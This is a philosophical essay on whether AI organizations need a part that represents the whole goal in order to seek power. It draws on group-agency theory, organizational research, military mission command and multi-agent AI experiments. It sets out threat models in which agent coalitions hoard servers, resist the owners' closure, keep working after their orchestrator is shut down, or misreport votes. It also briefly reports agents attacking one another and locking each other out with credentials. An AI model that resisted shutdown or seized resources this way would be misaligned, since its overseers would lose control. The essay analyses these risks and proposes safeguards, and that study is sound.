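Only an agent can have corporate attitudes. List takes the conditions for agency from *Group Agency* (List and Pettit 2011). An agent needs beliefs about its environment, goals for that environment, and a capacity to act on its goals in line with its beliefs. A goal is any state that guides the system toward a target, so even a thermostat is a trivial agent. A group must also be reasonably coherent to justify calling it an agent, much as Dennett's intentional stance requires. List says a stampeding crowd doesn't qualify, because the reactions of individuals explain the stampede better.

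List and Pettit claim that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes only *holistically*. Suppose all three agents had opposed the data center because they expected demand to fall. All three would still have voted against the purchase, but the premise-centered procedure would have rejected it instead of approving it. To predict the company's decision, an observer needs only the procedure and the agents' judgments on all the connected questions. Pettit stresses that an exact copy of the members, equally ready to follow the procedure, would make the same decisions. List compares this to the relation between mental states and the brain, on the view that the brain fixes a person's beliefs even though no simple formula translates brain states into beliefs.

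### Doubts about group minds

The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that talk of a group's attitudes is a metaphor for what all or most of its members think. On this view, the hosting company doesn't want the data center it is buying. Pettit replies that summaries of members' attitudes can be inconsistent with one another, so they can't explain how a group pursues a purpose over time.

Sylvan (2012) argues in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* that List and Pettit's central inference is invalid. They note that a group may believe something few of its members believe, and infer that its beliefs don't reduce neatly to the members' attitudes. But the group's belief might depend on a weaker attitude that the members have toward the same proposition. For example, all three agents might be willing to let "we should buy" stand as the company's position, although none of them believes it.

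This is a gap in the argument, and groups of people often work that way, but the explanation probably doesn't fit every case. Pettit points out that the members form the intention to act on the result only after the chair announces it, and because of the announcement. Sylvan could answer that they had already agreed to accept whatever the procedure produced, but that agreement is an attitude toward the procedure, not the data center. If a program sends the order as soon as the votes are in, the agents may never need an attitude toward the purchase beyond their original opposition.

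Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts that the intentions we ascribe to groups can't all be both rational and fixed by a rule that applies to the members' attitudes. List and Pettit conclude that no rule fixes some of them. Flanagan says they tacitly assume that we could identify a group's intention without knowing such a rule. We can do this for a person, who can tell us. A group can't, so we have to work out its intention from its members' votes and the rule for counting them. Flanagan therefore concludes that rules fix the intentions we identify and that some of these intentions aren't fully rational. For example, people treat a majority for a verdict as the court's decision even when the judges' published reasons imply a majority for the other side.

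Most people make errors of reasoning without ceasing to be agents, and List holds groups to the same standard, so an occasional inconsistent verdict wouldn't disqualify a court. Flanagan's claim about identifying intentions also seems too strong for an AI organization. Observers could use the methods of MacDermott and Kenton to infer a company's goals from how it behaves or adapts, without seeing any votes.

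In *Group Agency and Individualism*, Rovane (2014) accepts that group agents exist but doubts that counting votes can create them. Members who vote the same way often do so for different reasons, so their votes on a series of questions are unlikely to show the pattern of one agent's reasoning. Rovane thinks a real group agent exists when people deliberate together from the group's point of view. Some of each person's thoughts then belong to the group, and the rest form a point of view smaller than a whole human being's.

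Pettit disagrees about the members. He holds that a person remains a single agent who decides whether to act for the group or for herself, and that even when those conflict, two persons cannot in any sense compete inside one head. This part of the dispute is easier to settle for AI agents, since an engineer can start one copy of a model only to deliberate for the company and another to run the sales unit. If every copy that deliberates for the company reads all of the company's aims and past decisions, each can represent the whole goal. But the thoughts that make up Rovane's group agent may also be scattered among its members, and in that case no single copy has to represent the whole goal.

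Much of this debate concerns whether a group's attitudes reduce to its members' attitudes. Premise 3, that whatever connects the means to the goal represents the whole goal, is a separate issue. Even if a simple formula derives the company's decision from nine judgments about demand, the offer and the price, none of those judgments is in favor of buying.

### Where the goal sits in such a group

All three agents in the data-center case may know the owners' objective and judge each condition with customers in mind. Premise 3 would then be true, but the argument's conclusion, that some part of the organization is power-seeking, wouldn't follow. Every agent that represents the goal rejects acquiring the data center as a means to it, and would honestly say so if asked.

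The dilemma threatens premise 3 itself only if it arises over the goal. Suppose the owners let the agents set the company's objective by voting on three aims: gaining customers, avoiding interruptions and staying independent of any one supplier. Each agent rejects a different aim and accepts the other two. Each aim passes by two votes to one, so the company adopts all three and has a goal that no agent shares.

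That goal doesn't seem to be in the voting procedure, which counts votes and would work the same for any question. The chair is more likely to hold it. If the chair only takes the votes and "let[s] logic decide", as Pettit puts it, a short program could do the job. But List and Pettit note that nothing marks certain propositions as premises, since one person's premise may be another's conclusion. A chair who wanted the data center could therefore ask for votes on the three conditions, while one who didn't could ask for a direct vote. If the chair chooses between these votes with the company's aims in mind, the chair is guided by the whole goal and is effectively an orchestrator.

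The written record contains all three aims, and an agent that reads all of it before each decision represents, together with the record, the whole goal, as an orchestrator does with its prompt. However, the agents may look up one aim at a time. An agent that reviews supply contracts needs only the aim of independence, and an agent that schedules repairs needs only the one about interruptions. Conflicts between the aims would then go back to a vote, and no agent would have to apply all three.

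In that case, the best answer is probably List's, that the goal is a state of the whole organization, which consists of its members and their procedures. This state guides what the company does, since different votes would have given the company different aims and led to different actions. Premise 3 is then true only if the group counts as one of its own parts. Pettit considers the objection that a system isn't an agent if someone arranged its behavior in advance, and replies that groups form their own judgments. The case of an AI organization is less clear because its designer may have chosen both the questions and the rule for combining the answers, though even then the designer didn't decide how the agents would vote.

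An inspector can still intervene in such a group without finding a power-seeking agent. Each condition for buying the data center passed by two votes to one, so changing any one of the six yes votes would have blocked the purchase. The agents could also have blocked it themselves by misreporting their views. Agent A, for example, thought the offer was sound but could have reported that it wasn't. List calls voting rules manipulable when members can gain by misreporting in this way. The company bought the data center because its agents answered each question honestly instead of voting for the outcome they wanted.

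### Many goals and the same means

A group may also converge on power without having any goal as a group. *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, a post on LessWrong, considers agents with different but compatible goals, who have a reason to cooperate on any subgoal that helps all of them. As more agents join, fewer subgoals help everyone, and those that still do are useful for almost any goal. The pressure toward power here comes from the number and variety of agents, whereas in Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence it comes from an agent's intelligence and the usefulness of power for its goal.

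Suppose there are 100 specialized subgoals, each with a 30% chance of helping any given agent, while extra compute has a 95% chance. Two agents will share nine specialized subgoals on average. Ten agents will almost certainly share none, but there is a 60% chance that compute helps all ten. With 50 agents, that chance falls to about 8%, so even compute may not help every member of a large enough group. According to the post, large coalitions will still form around general subgoals if agents achieve disproportionately more by working together.

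The hosting company's units could form such a coalition. The capacity unit wants servers for its reserve, the reliability unit for its backups, the sales unit to have more to sell, and the legal unit to avoid penalties for broken service agreements. Pettit notes that groups often agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons, and these four could vote for more servers without any of them considering the owners' objective. The conclusion that some part of the company is power-seeking would then be true, because each unit would be seeking power for its own mandate, even though nothing connected the servers to the whole goal.

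Such a coalition may be slow to give up what it has acquired. If keeping the servers takes three of the four votes, the company will keep them until two units no longer have reasons to want them, even if customers would have been better off without the servers much earlier.

The argument depends on the agents' goals being compatible, but agents with compatible goals can still conflict if they have to compete for the means. For example, the agents in Anthropic's job queue had compatible goals but fought over a limited number of places. The post partly addresses this by predicting that crowds will prefer resources they can share without using them up, such as administrator credentials, to resources they have to split, such as money. But credentials also let one agent lock out the rest, as happened in Anthropic's migration experiment.

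One commenter on the post suggested that agents who dislike where the crowd is heading could coordinate to stop it. The commenter admitted that this is fragile, because agents who benefit from the trend have a reason to prevent it, but added that developers could design agents to make coordination easier. In the hosting company, a legal unit that insists on the owners' right to close at 90 days' notice might refuse to join a coalition for more backups.

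Another commenter compared the situation to *Highlander*, a story in which immortals kill one another until the last one gains all their power. The commenter suggested that people may cooperate only because none of them can accomplish much alone, and that ruling alone is a convergent goal. This objection is serious for agents that can do without one another, but weaker for units that depend on each other's work, such as a reliability unit that can't sign up the customers who pay for its sites. However, the units of an AI organization may all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and permissions. A unit that obtained the others' permissions could then do their jobs too, and would have much less reason to keep sharing power with them.

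## Whether new strategies need a planner who sees the whole objective

Procedures, feedback loops and evolved rules work best in conditions like those that shaped them. But much of the worry about power-seeking is that a capable system will find a way to gain power that nobody prepared for. This is the best argument so far for premise 3, the claim that whatever connects the means to the goal represents the whole goal.

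Suppose a regulator bans the hosting company from buying or leasing servers, and the company has no procedure for what to do next. It could pay businesses for the use of their office computers at night. The capacity unit would gain compute, but the reliability unit would have to cope with thousands of machines that people switch off without warning, and the legal unit would be responsible for customers' data stored in other companies' offices. The company has never tried anything similar, so to judge the plan in advance, something has to predict these effects and decide whether the extra customers would justify the extra downtime, a trade-off that no unit's subgoal determines. The defender concludes that a company which finds new ways to gain power must have a part that compares unfamiliar plans by their effect on the whole goal.

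This argument is only as strong as the words "in advance", because there are other ways to arrive at a new strategy.

### Foresight, trial and error, and recombination

An agent uses foresight when it predicts how unfamiliar plans would turn out and picks one before acting. An organization can instead act first and keep only what works, as in natural selection or the homeostat's random search. New strategies can also come from recombination, in which several agents each solve an immediate problem and their solutions fit together into an arrangement nobody designed.

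An observer may not be able to tell from the finished strategy alone how it came about, but its history usually helps. Trial and error leaves failures behind, and recombination leaves a series of small changes that each made sense to the agent that made it. A complicated plan that works the first time is better evidence of foresight than either of these.

Foresight matters most when failures do serious damage. Suppose the company has 25 possible ways around the regulator's ban, only one of which works, and each failed attempt carries a 10% chance that the regulator closes the company. If the company tries them in random order, it has a 37% chance of finding the one that works before it is closed. If a planner can narrow the list to five that include the right one, the chance rises to 82%. An organization trying to avoid a shutdown may get only one attempt, so this part of the defender's argument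 is sound.

### A navigation team loses an instrument

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) uses a case from a large ship to challenge the common expectation that a group reorganizes its work by foresight, whether an outside designer or the members themselves do the thinking. As the ship entered a harbor, an engineering breakdown disabled an important piece of navigational equipment. The navigation team still had to do its job, but the demands had suddenly changed.

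The way a team organizes such work can change how much arithmetic it has to do. A team without a working gyrocompass, for example, can still measure the angle between the ship's bow and a landmark. To draw the line to the landmark on a chart, it has to add that angle to the magnetic compass reading and then add two corrections, one for the ship's own magnetism and one for the difference between magnetic and true north. Three landmarks take nine additions. If someone works out the ship's true heading once and the team reuses it for all three, the total falls to five.

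According to Hutchins, the team searched rather chaotically, repeatedly changing how it did its calculations and how it divided them up, then settled into a stable new arrangement. In hindsight, the arrangement was the sort of solution one would hope a designer could produce.

Hutchins found that conscious reflection explained some of the changes but not the new division of mental work, which arose as individuals adapted to what they saw as the demands of their own tasks. For example, someone who had fallen behind might pass on a half-finished sum, and the person who received it might find it easier to finish the sum than to send it back. Hutchins argues that the arrangement was "discovered by the organization itself before it was discovered by any of the participants", though the members may have understood it once it existed.

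Simon's warning about saying that an organization "knows" something applies here too, but in this case we can say fairly concretely that the solution was in the pattern of who did which calculation and passed the result to whom. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins argues more broadly that the way a group divides its labor often gives it properties quite different from those of its members.

The team's members also had overlapping knowledge, an advantage that many AI organizations lack. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier study by Hutchins, explains that this overlap makes such teams robust when one person fails. Tu and Wang, in *The Prime Dynamics of System Computation*, turned Hutchins's case into a simulation with feedback loops. In their model, members notice and correct one another's errors only if they know enough about one another's jobs and have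 attention to spare, and they gain that knowledge by sharing tasks. The model assumes these links, so it illustrates Hutchins's explanation but doesn't independently confirm it. It does suggest that units that know nothing about one another's work would find it harder to reorganize themselves.

Hutchins's case is good evidence that a group can find an efficient arrangement before any member can describe it. It is much weaker evidence about premise 3, because everyone on the team presumably knew the goal was to bring the ship in safely, even though they had no shared plan for how to do it. They could also see quickly whether an arrangement worked, since lines drawn from correct bearings should meet at nearly the same point on the chart. The hosting company, by contrast, might have to wait years to find out whether a ten-year supply contract was a mistake.

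### Crews that picture the whole deck

On the flight deck of an aircraft carrier, a small error can cause a catastrophe, so crews can't learn mainly by making mistakes. *Collective Mind in Organizations* (Weick and Roberts, 1993) attributes their reliability to "heedful interrelating", which *Operationalizing Heedful Interrelating* (Stephens and Lyddy, 2016) divides into three components. Crew members contribute actions, picture the whole system of work that these actions make up, and adjust their own actions to fit that picture, which Weick and Roberts call subordinating. For example, a pilot about to land gets instructions from several people in different places but can treat them as if they came from one source.

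In an essay on the Mann Gulch forest fire, Weick writes that people with a picture of the whole system can "run the group in their head", so if someone leaves a role, any of the others can take it over and do a credible job. He also reports that the people who avoid accidents on aircraft carriers make sure they have a way out before they get into anything. Each person exercises this foresight using a representation of the whole system.

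The two studies explain different things, so this need not conflict with Hutchins. McKinley, Wood and Moon (2011) note that Weick and Roberts were interested in high-reliability organizations, which produce outputs dependably and with little variation. A crew that lands planes safely every day is repeating a difficult task, while the team Hutchins studied was looking for a new way to do one. People may well find an arrangement without having it in mind, but then need to picture it to keep it working.

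The system that crew members picture is also different from the whole goal. A sailor can know how a landing depends on everyone's work without knowing why the ship is in that part of the ocean. Likewise, a scheduling agent in the hosting company might know what every other agent is doing but not know that the owners want customers. If Weick and Roberts are right, it would help if every agent knew how its work fits with the others', but none of them would need to represent the owners' objective to know that.

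It is also unclear how much of a group's success comes from its members' picture of the whole. Stephens and Lyddy had 50 teams of three students compose a song, and studied short video clips of them working. Teams felt more like a single unit when their members divided their attention between themselves and others and responded to one another more readily. Responsive communication also predicted how well a team performed. Some of the benefit may therefore come from responding promptly to teammates, which people can do without thinking about the whole.

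### Search that starts near the problem

Cyert and March, whose department store priced goods by a fixed rule, also explained how firms change their rules. As *Structuring the situation* (2023) describes the process, a unit has a numerical goal and an aspiration level, which is the result it regards as good enough. It adjusts this level based on its own past results and those of similar organizations. When its performance falls below the aspiration level, it searches for alternatives, first close to the problem and to what it already does, then further away if nothing nearby is good enough. It considers alternatives one at a time and stops at the first that seems good enough.

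More than 200 studies have examined this model, most of them using profitability as the goal. Firms with disappointing profits make changes such as raising research spending, launching products or changing strategy. When firms miss a narrower goal, they make changes related to that goal. Firms that lose market share change their market position, and firms that have accidents improve their safety. When pharmaceutical companies make slow progress in research, they move from nearby to more distant search, as the model predicts. The evidence that searches triggered by a problem usually start nearby is more limited, because most studies looked at search in general. Organizations may also search nearby simply because that tends to be more efficient.

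The findings on profitability give premise 3 some support. Profit is close to the whole goal of many firms, and a shortfall in it prompts changes throughout the organization. But managers learn from a shortfall only that something is wrong. They still have to find a remedy, and they may look for one that suits their own department.

This kind of search can lead the hosting company to new strategies. If the capacity unit is short of servers, it might ask its usual supplier, then other suppliers, then leasing firms, and then think of renting office computers at night, all in response to the same shortage. In *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, Tyre and von Hippel (1997) studied how people solved problems with new factory equipment, and found that different settings offered different clues, ideas and resources. Local search may therefore find what a central planner would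 miss. An agent that deals with suppliers every day might hear about idle office computers long before the orchestrator does.

However, a unit that searches only when it falls short won't look for ways to double the company's compute while things are going well. It will also tend to miss plans that require several changes at once. Suppose the company has 10 hours of downtime a year. New scheduling software alone would raise this to 12 hours, and contracts that let the company delay customers' work would alone raise it to 14, but together they would cut it to 4. If each unit tries its own change in one month out of ten, chosen at random, and drops it when downtime rises, they will try both in the same month only about once in 100 months. A planner that could predict the combined effect would find this pair of changes right away.

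### Foresight without the whole goal

But that planner needs to consider only downtime. The main weakness in the defender's argument is that needing foresight doesn't imply needing foresight about the whole goal. An agent can be inventive in pursuing a very narrow goal. In Anthropic's migration experiment, each agent had only a narrow task, yet the agents automated their attacks on one another.

The defender can reply that a new plan often helps one subgoal and harms another, so something has to weigh the two effects. The plan to rent office computers does have such mixed effects. But units can vet the plan in turn, like the pair of agents that could replace the orchestrator. Each unit predicts the plan's effect on its own subgoal and checks that effect against a fixed limit. The company would then choose an unfamiliar way to get more compute on the basis of predictions, although no part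 of it compared plans by their effect on the whole goal.

The method will reject a plan that exceeds the limit on downtime by a minute, even if the plan would bring in a million customers, and it may accept one that meets every limit but is much worse than another that no unit proposed. A planner for the whole goal could avoid both mistakes, so it would probably make the company better at finding ways to gain power. The defender's argument is therefore better support for the claim that such a planner is useful than for the claim that it is necessary.

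### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts how its environment behaves. This seems to imply that an organization does need a planner who sees the whole objective.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the current state, has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability that an action in one state leads to another never changes. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. For every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the maximum failure rate. The agent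 doesn't choose its actions at random.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An outsider who knows only how the agent responds to each goal can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose a server order arrives on time with probability 0.8 and the agent is at least 80% as successful as the best possible one. If the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.063. For goals of 1,001 steps, the maximum error falls to 0.02.

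The proof works by making the agent bet. The outsider asks it to achieve either of two outcomes over the next ten orders, that at most seven arrive on time or that more than seven do, and the agent has to choose with its first action. If each order has a 0.8 probability of arriving on time, the chance that more than seven do is 68%, so a good agent bets on that. If the outsider changes the number from seven to eight, the chance of exceeding it falls to 38%, and the agent switches its bet. The switch at eight out of ten shows that the agent treats the probability as about 0.8. The outsider can do this for every action and state, and using more orders gives a more precise answer.

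Richens and colleagues also show that this doesn't work for an agent that pursues only immediate results, because even perfect behavior need not reveal anything about the probabilities. They then trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

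Real organizations rarely see everything that matters, and language models usually act with some randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both conditions, if δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could choose between its two bets by flipping a coin, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result for hidden environments is counterintuitive. The agent's knowledge of the world shows only in its first move, when it places its bet. After that, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has.

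### Where a company's world model would be

The theorem doesn't depend on what is inside the agent, so in principle it could apply to a whole company. The proof requires competence at many objectives, including odd ones like ensuring that at most seven of ten orders arrive on time. The hosting company as described so far has only one objective, so it doesn't qualify. An AI organization that accepts any job its owners give it comes closer to meeting the requirement.

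Even then, the theorem wouldn't show that any one part contains the model. Suppose the owners ask the company to pursue one of two goals: having at least eight of the next ten orders arrive on time, or winning its next three lawsuits. The capacity unit puts the chance of the first at 68%. The legal unit gives each case an 80% chance of success, so it puts the chance of winning all three at 51%. A short program compares the two numbers and picks the first goal. By asking many such questions, an outsider could recover the probabilities for both orders and lawsuits. But only the company as a whole has the complete model, because the capacity unit knows nothing about courts, the legal unit knows nothing about suppliers, and the program has no information about either.

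The model also wouldn't include a goal. Richens and colleagues work out the model from an agent's goal and behavior. They contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out the goal from the behavior and a model of the world. They stress that they have proved only that the agent's behavior encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The term "world model" is also loose, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that even a policy for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

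The theorem's assumptions do give premise 3 some support. If an organization can take on any new goal, some part of it has to receive the goal and change what the organization does in response. In the example, a program does this by reading the owners' request and sending each half to the right unit. The program arguably steers by the whole goal, but it doesn't plan, so premise 4 doesn't imply that it is power-seeking.

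### Swarms with and without a chief executive

Experiments with groups of AI agents offer more direct evidence about planners. In August 2026, Anthropic described a swarm of 45 agents that looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and identical instructions. The agents could talk on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Nobody assigned roles, but the agents built their own tools and learned to specialize in particular kinds of flaws.

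With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Agents that worked separately on assigned sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm found about three times as many flaws per token overall, but roughly half of its finds were outside the core code that the separate agents had to search. Within that code, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. They found only 12 of the same flaws, so the swarm's freedom to choose where to search changed what it found.

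A second experiment compared ways of organizing a swarm. Groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were told only to form teams and work together, others got a list of teams to form, and in the rest one agent was chief executive and the others had to take assignments from it. The different instructions had little effect. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players.

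Which model the agents ran mattered more than the hierarchy. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted by mostly avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with real work on shared files.

This experiment can't establish that an orchestrator makes no difference. If the models weren't capable of making a good game, even an excellent chief executive might not have improved the result. The agent given that title also may not have done any useful planning.

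The agents in these swarms also often thought alike, which limits what a swarm can discover. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked another swarm to make something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of the same two kinds of program. If 45 agents each had an independent 5% chance of thinking of a certain new route, there would be a 90% chance that at least one did, but if they all thought alike, the chance would stay at 5%. Agents with identical instructions can still diverge once they have done different work, as the security swarm shows, but adding copies of a model may add much less inventiveness than adding people.

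Most importantly for premise 3, every agent in both experiments knew the overall task. No agent assigned the work in the security swarm, but each of its 45 members could judge a new idea by whether it would help find flaws. A better test would give the agents only narrow subgoals, without telling any of them the overall task, and block the routes they already know. If such a group still found new routes that served the overall task, that would be strong evidence against premise 3. Telling one agent the overall task, and later all of them, would then show how much that knowledge adds.

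## Commander's intent and the deliberate sharing of the whole goal

Many armies tell their units what the wider operation is for, because battles seldom go as planned and units can't always reach headquarters. Under this approach, called mission command, the commander explains what result is needed and why, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. If units need to know the purpose of the wider operation to cope with surprises, an organization whose units know only their own subgoals should do well only while conditions stay roughly as its designers expected.

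### From Moltke to current doctrine

The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the approach to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena. The reformers realized that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, promoted *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics". He thought no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he wanted commanders to issue only essential orders. Subordinates received a goal, resources and a deadline, and had to adapt to what they saw, even if that meant departing from earlier instructions.

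The American general Ulysses Grant gave orders of this kind in 1864. He told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, explained that he wanted all the Union armies to work together, and left the details to Sherman. Sherman saw how his task could help the other armies, and replied that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general.

The US Army now asks commanders to express such aims in a short statement called the commander's intent, which may have three parts. The purpose explains how the operation serves the higher commander's aims. The key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, such as controlling certain terrain. The end state describes the conditions the commander wants when the operation ends. For the hosting company's capacity unit, the purpose might be to prevent customers from losing service, a key task might be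 to keep enough servers for the hospitals, and the end state might be a company that meets demand with few idle servers. Unlike a standing mandate, this end state would help the unit see when more servers were no longer useful.

Each commander's intent has to fit within the intent of the commander two levels up. The British Army's *Land Operations*, in force from 2017 to 2022, had the same rule. So a company commander, who reports to a battalion commander, should also know what the brigade commander wants. In a large army, the brigade commander's aim is much narrower than the whole goal. If an organization has six levels, the rule requires only the second and third to know the top commander's aim, and everyone below them has a narrower aim that overlaps with the aims above it.

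People who also know the intent two levels up can notice when their immediate superior has misunderstood it. If each level instead hears only from the level above, and misstates the intent 10% of the time when passing it on, the intent reaches the sixth level intact 59% of the time.

Intent restricts subordinates as well as freeing them. The US Army requires them to depart from orders that no longer fit if they can't reach their commander or would lose a brief opportunity by waiting. But they must act within the commander's intent and consider whether they will disrupt the rest of the operation. The Australian Army Research Centre stresses that mission command is therefore not pure decentralization. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* also combines the freedom to act with a duty to fulfill the superior's intention. In *Developing Command and Control* (2025), the ministry still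 considers the principles of mission command valid for tactical commanders.

### How well commanders pass on their intent

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested whether this works. They wanted to know what people do when procedures don't fit. In an earlier field study of technicians using a computer system to solve problems, the correct path differed from the planned one in 78% of cases. Research on nuclear power plants had found that operators sometimes stuck to a procedure that no longer fit, and sometimes adapted without knowing enough to do it well. In the hosting company, keeping an outdated reserve of servers would be the first error, and skipping the owners' approval for a restart would be the second.

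Four US Army battalion commanders and their staffs took part, along with four company commanders from each battalion. Each battalion commander received a brigade's order and wrote a battalion order that included a statement of intent. The company commanders then wrote their own orders and explained them to the battalion commander. An investigator read all the orders and invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, something prevented a company from completing its mission, but the company could still help achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly and had to decide what to do next.

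Each battalion commander described what the company commanders should do. The company commanders, who didn't hear this, thought aloud on video about what they would do, and the battalion commander judged whether their decisions matched his intent. The battalion commanders found a match in 17 of 32 cases, or 53%. But in three of these, the company commander had misread the situation and chosen the expected action by coincidence. In another three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the reasoning was "along the right lines". Counting these six as mismatches lowers the match rate to 34%.

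Company commanders who matched their superior's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighboring units. Those who didn't match it generally didn't mention the intent. Some misunderstood tactics or waited for more information, and some stuck to their assigned mission even when events elsewhere threatened the larger aim. Shattuck and Woods suggest that the intent statements were part of the problem, because they often described a specific method. Such a statement doesn't help much when the method becomes impossible.

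With only 32 cases, the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 52%, even if the cases were independent, which they weren't. The experiment had no comparison group without intent statements, so we can't tell how much the statements helped. The standard was the battalion commander's own answer, which may not have been the best one.

Later research has explored why mission command is difficult in practice. According to doc.surf's *Mission command*, a 2020 study of Swedish company commanders found little tolerance for failure, and a 2025 study found that senior NATO officers interpreted the doctrine in different ways. Neither finding shows how often decisions match a superior's intent, so the 34% figure still depends on one experiment. Engineers could run a better experiment with AI agents by giving hundreds of copies of a unit the same surprise, including the intent in only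 half of their instructions, and comparing the decisions with what the orchestrator wanted.

### What armies suggest about premise 3

Mission command gives some support to premise 3, that whatever connects the means to the goal represents the whole goal. Armies have strong reasons to find out what works, and many have concluded that narrow orders aren't enough when conditions change. But an army faces an enemy trying to ruin its plans, so it probably needs shared aims more than most companies do. Subordinates also usually know the aims of commanders only up to two levels above them, which suggests that even adaptable units can manage with part of the goal.

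The low match rate also raises the possibility that an organization can act coherently even when most of its units have a poor copy of the goal. Common training and procedures might make up for the misunderstandings, and a decision that surprises a superior may still serve the superior's aim. But Shattuck and Woods studied only decisions and didn't simulate the rest of the battle, so their results can't show whether the battalions would have acted coherently.

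Poor copies would also make inspection harder. If each of four units independently had a 34% chance of understanding the goal well enough to act on it after a surprise, there would be an 81% chance that at least one did and about a 1% chance that all four did. An inspector who found three units with distorted versions of the goal couldn't conclude that the fourth unit's version was distorted too.

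### How orchestrators brief other agents

Developers of AI organizations also have to decide how much to tell each agent. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic described a lead agent that divides a research question among subagents, which search in parallel. At first the lead agent sent short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its task.

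Most of this concerns the subagent's own task, not the user's wider aim. The short instructions failed mainly because they divided the work badly. A subagent could have known exactly why the user was asking about chips and still repeated another subagent's searches.

Walden Yan of the AI company Cognition argued for sharing much more in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). Yan imagined an orchestrator that must copy the video game Flappy Bird and assigns the background to one agent and the bird to another. The first makes scenery that looks like Super Mario, and the second makes a bird that doesn't match it. Sending both agents the original request wouldn't fully solve the problem, because each would still make style choices that the other couldn't see. Yan recommended that agents share the full record of their work, and at the time preferred having a single agent do the whole job in sequence.

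The British Army made a similar distinction between "vertical integration", which fits a unit's plan to its superiors' intent, and "horizontal integration", which helps units understand how their missions affect one another. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave brigade commanders clear objectives and great freedom but did little to coordinate their brigades. At one point a brigade watched while two others fought to capture a position.

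*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a 2026 engineering report from the coding company Cursor, describes two ways to divide work among agents. Cursor first gave its agents equal status, but they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. It then had planners study the whole project and create tasks, while workers completed those tasks without considering the big picture. Agents organized this way wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code in about a week.

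In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had sixteen agents work on the same program without an orchestrator. Each agent chose its own next task. This worked well while there were many separate bugs to fix. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler for most of the files, so that different agents would find different bugs.

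Cursor's workers show that many agents can contribute to a large project without attending to the whole goal, but software is a favorable case because tests reveal many mistakes quickly. Cursor's planners and Anthropic's lead agent also knew the overall task, so neither system shows what happens when no agent knows it.

### Sharing limits as well as aims

Suppose the hosting company's owners send every agent their original objective, to serve as many customers as possible without interruption. The reliability unit would then have a reason to give up a site with no customers, and the sales unit would have a reason to mention that the site is empty. But every unit could also work out that closing the company would interrupt service for all its customers, so the reliability unit would no longer be the only one with a reason to resist closure.

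The owners could reduce this danger by sharing their limits and reasons too. They could tell every agent that the owners may close any site or the whole company at any time, that no agent may make this harder, and that the owners want this power so they can correct mistakes. A unit given only a narrow task might never learn of such a limit. The Centre for Army Leadership, part of the British Army, similarly describes leaders as giving freedom of action "with a reason why and within a clear intent".

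However, sharing the goal increases the number of agents that could seek power for its sake. Premise 4 applies to a part that represents the whole goal, chooses power as a means and directs the effort to gain it. If only the orchestrator knows the goal, it is likely to be the only part that fits this description, but if 50 agents know it, any of them might. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance per year of deciding that the goal justifies resisting the owners. If the agents decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 will do so in a given year. If they all run on the same model and reason alike, the chance may stay near 2%, but if one agent decides to resist, the others might all join it rather than object.

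An organization that shares its goal with its members may also keep going after the owners shut down its orchestrator. For an army, this is an advantage. In 1943 strong winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their landing zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found nearby, and some German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure. The US Army requires its soldiers to use their initiative when orders stop arriving. AI agents that followed this rule might treat the shutdown of their orchestrator as a broken connection and continue its work. The owners could instead require agents that stop receiving orders to bring their current work to a safe stop and start nothing new.

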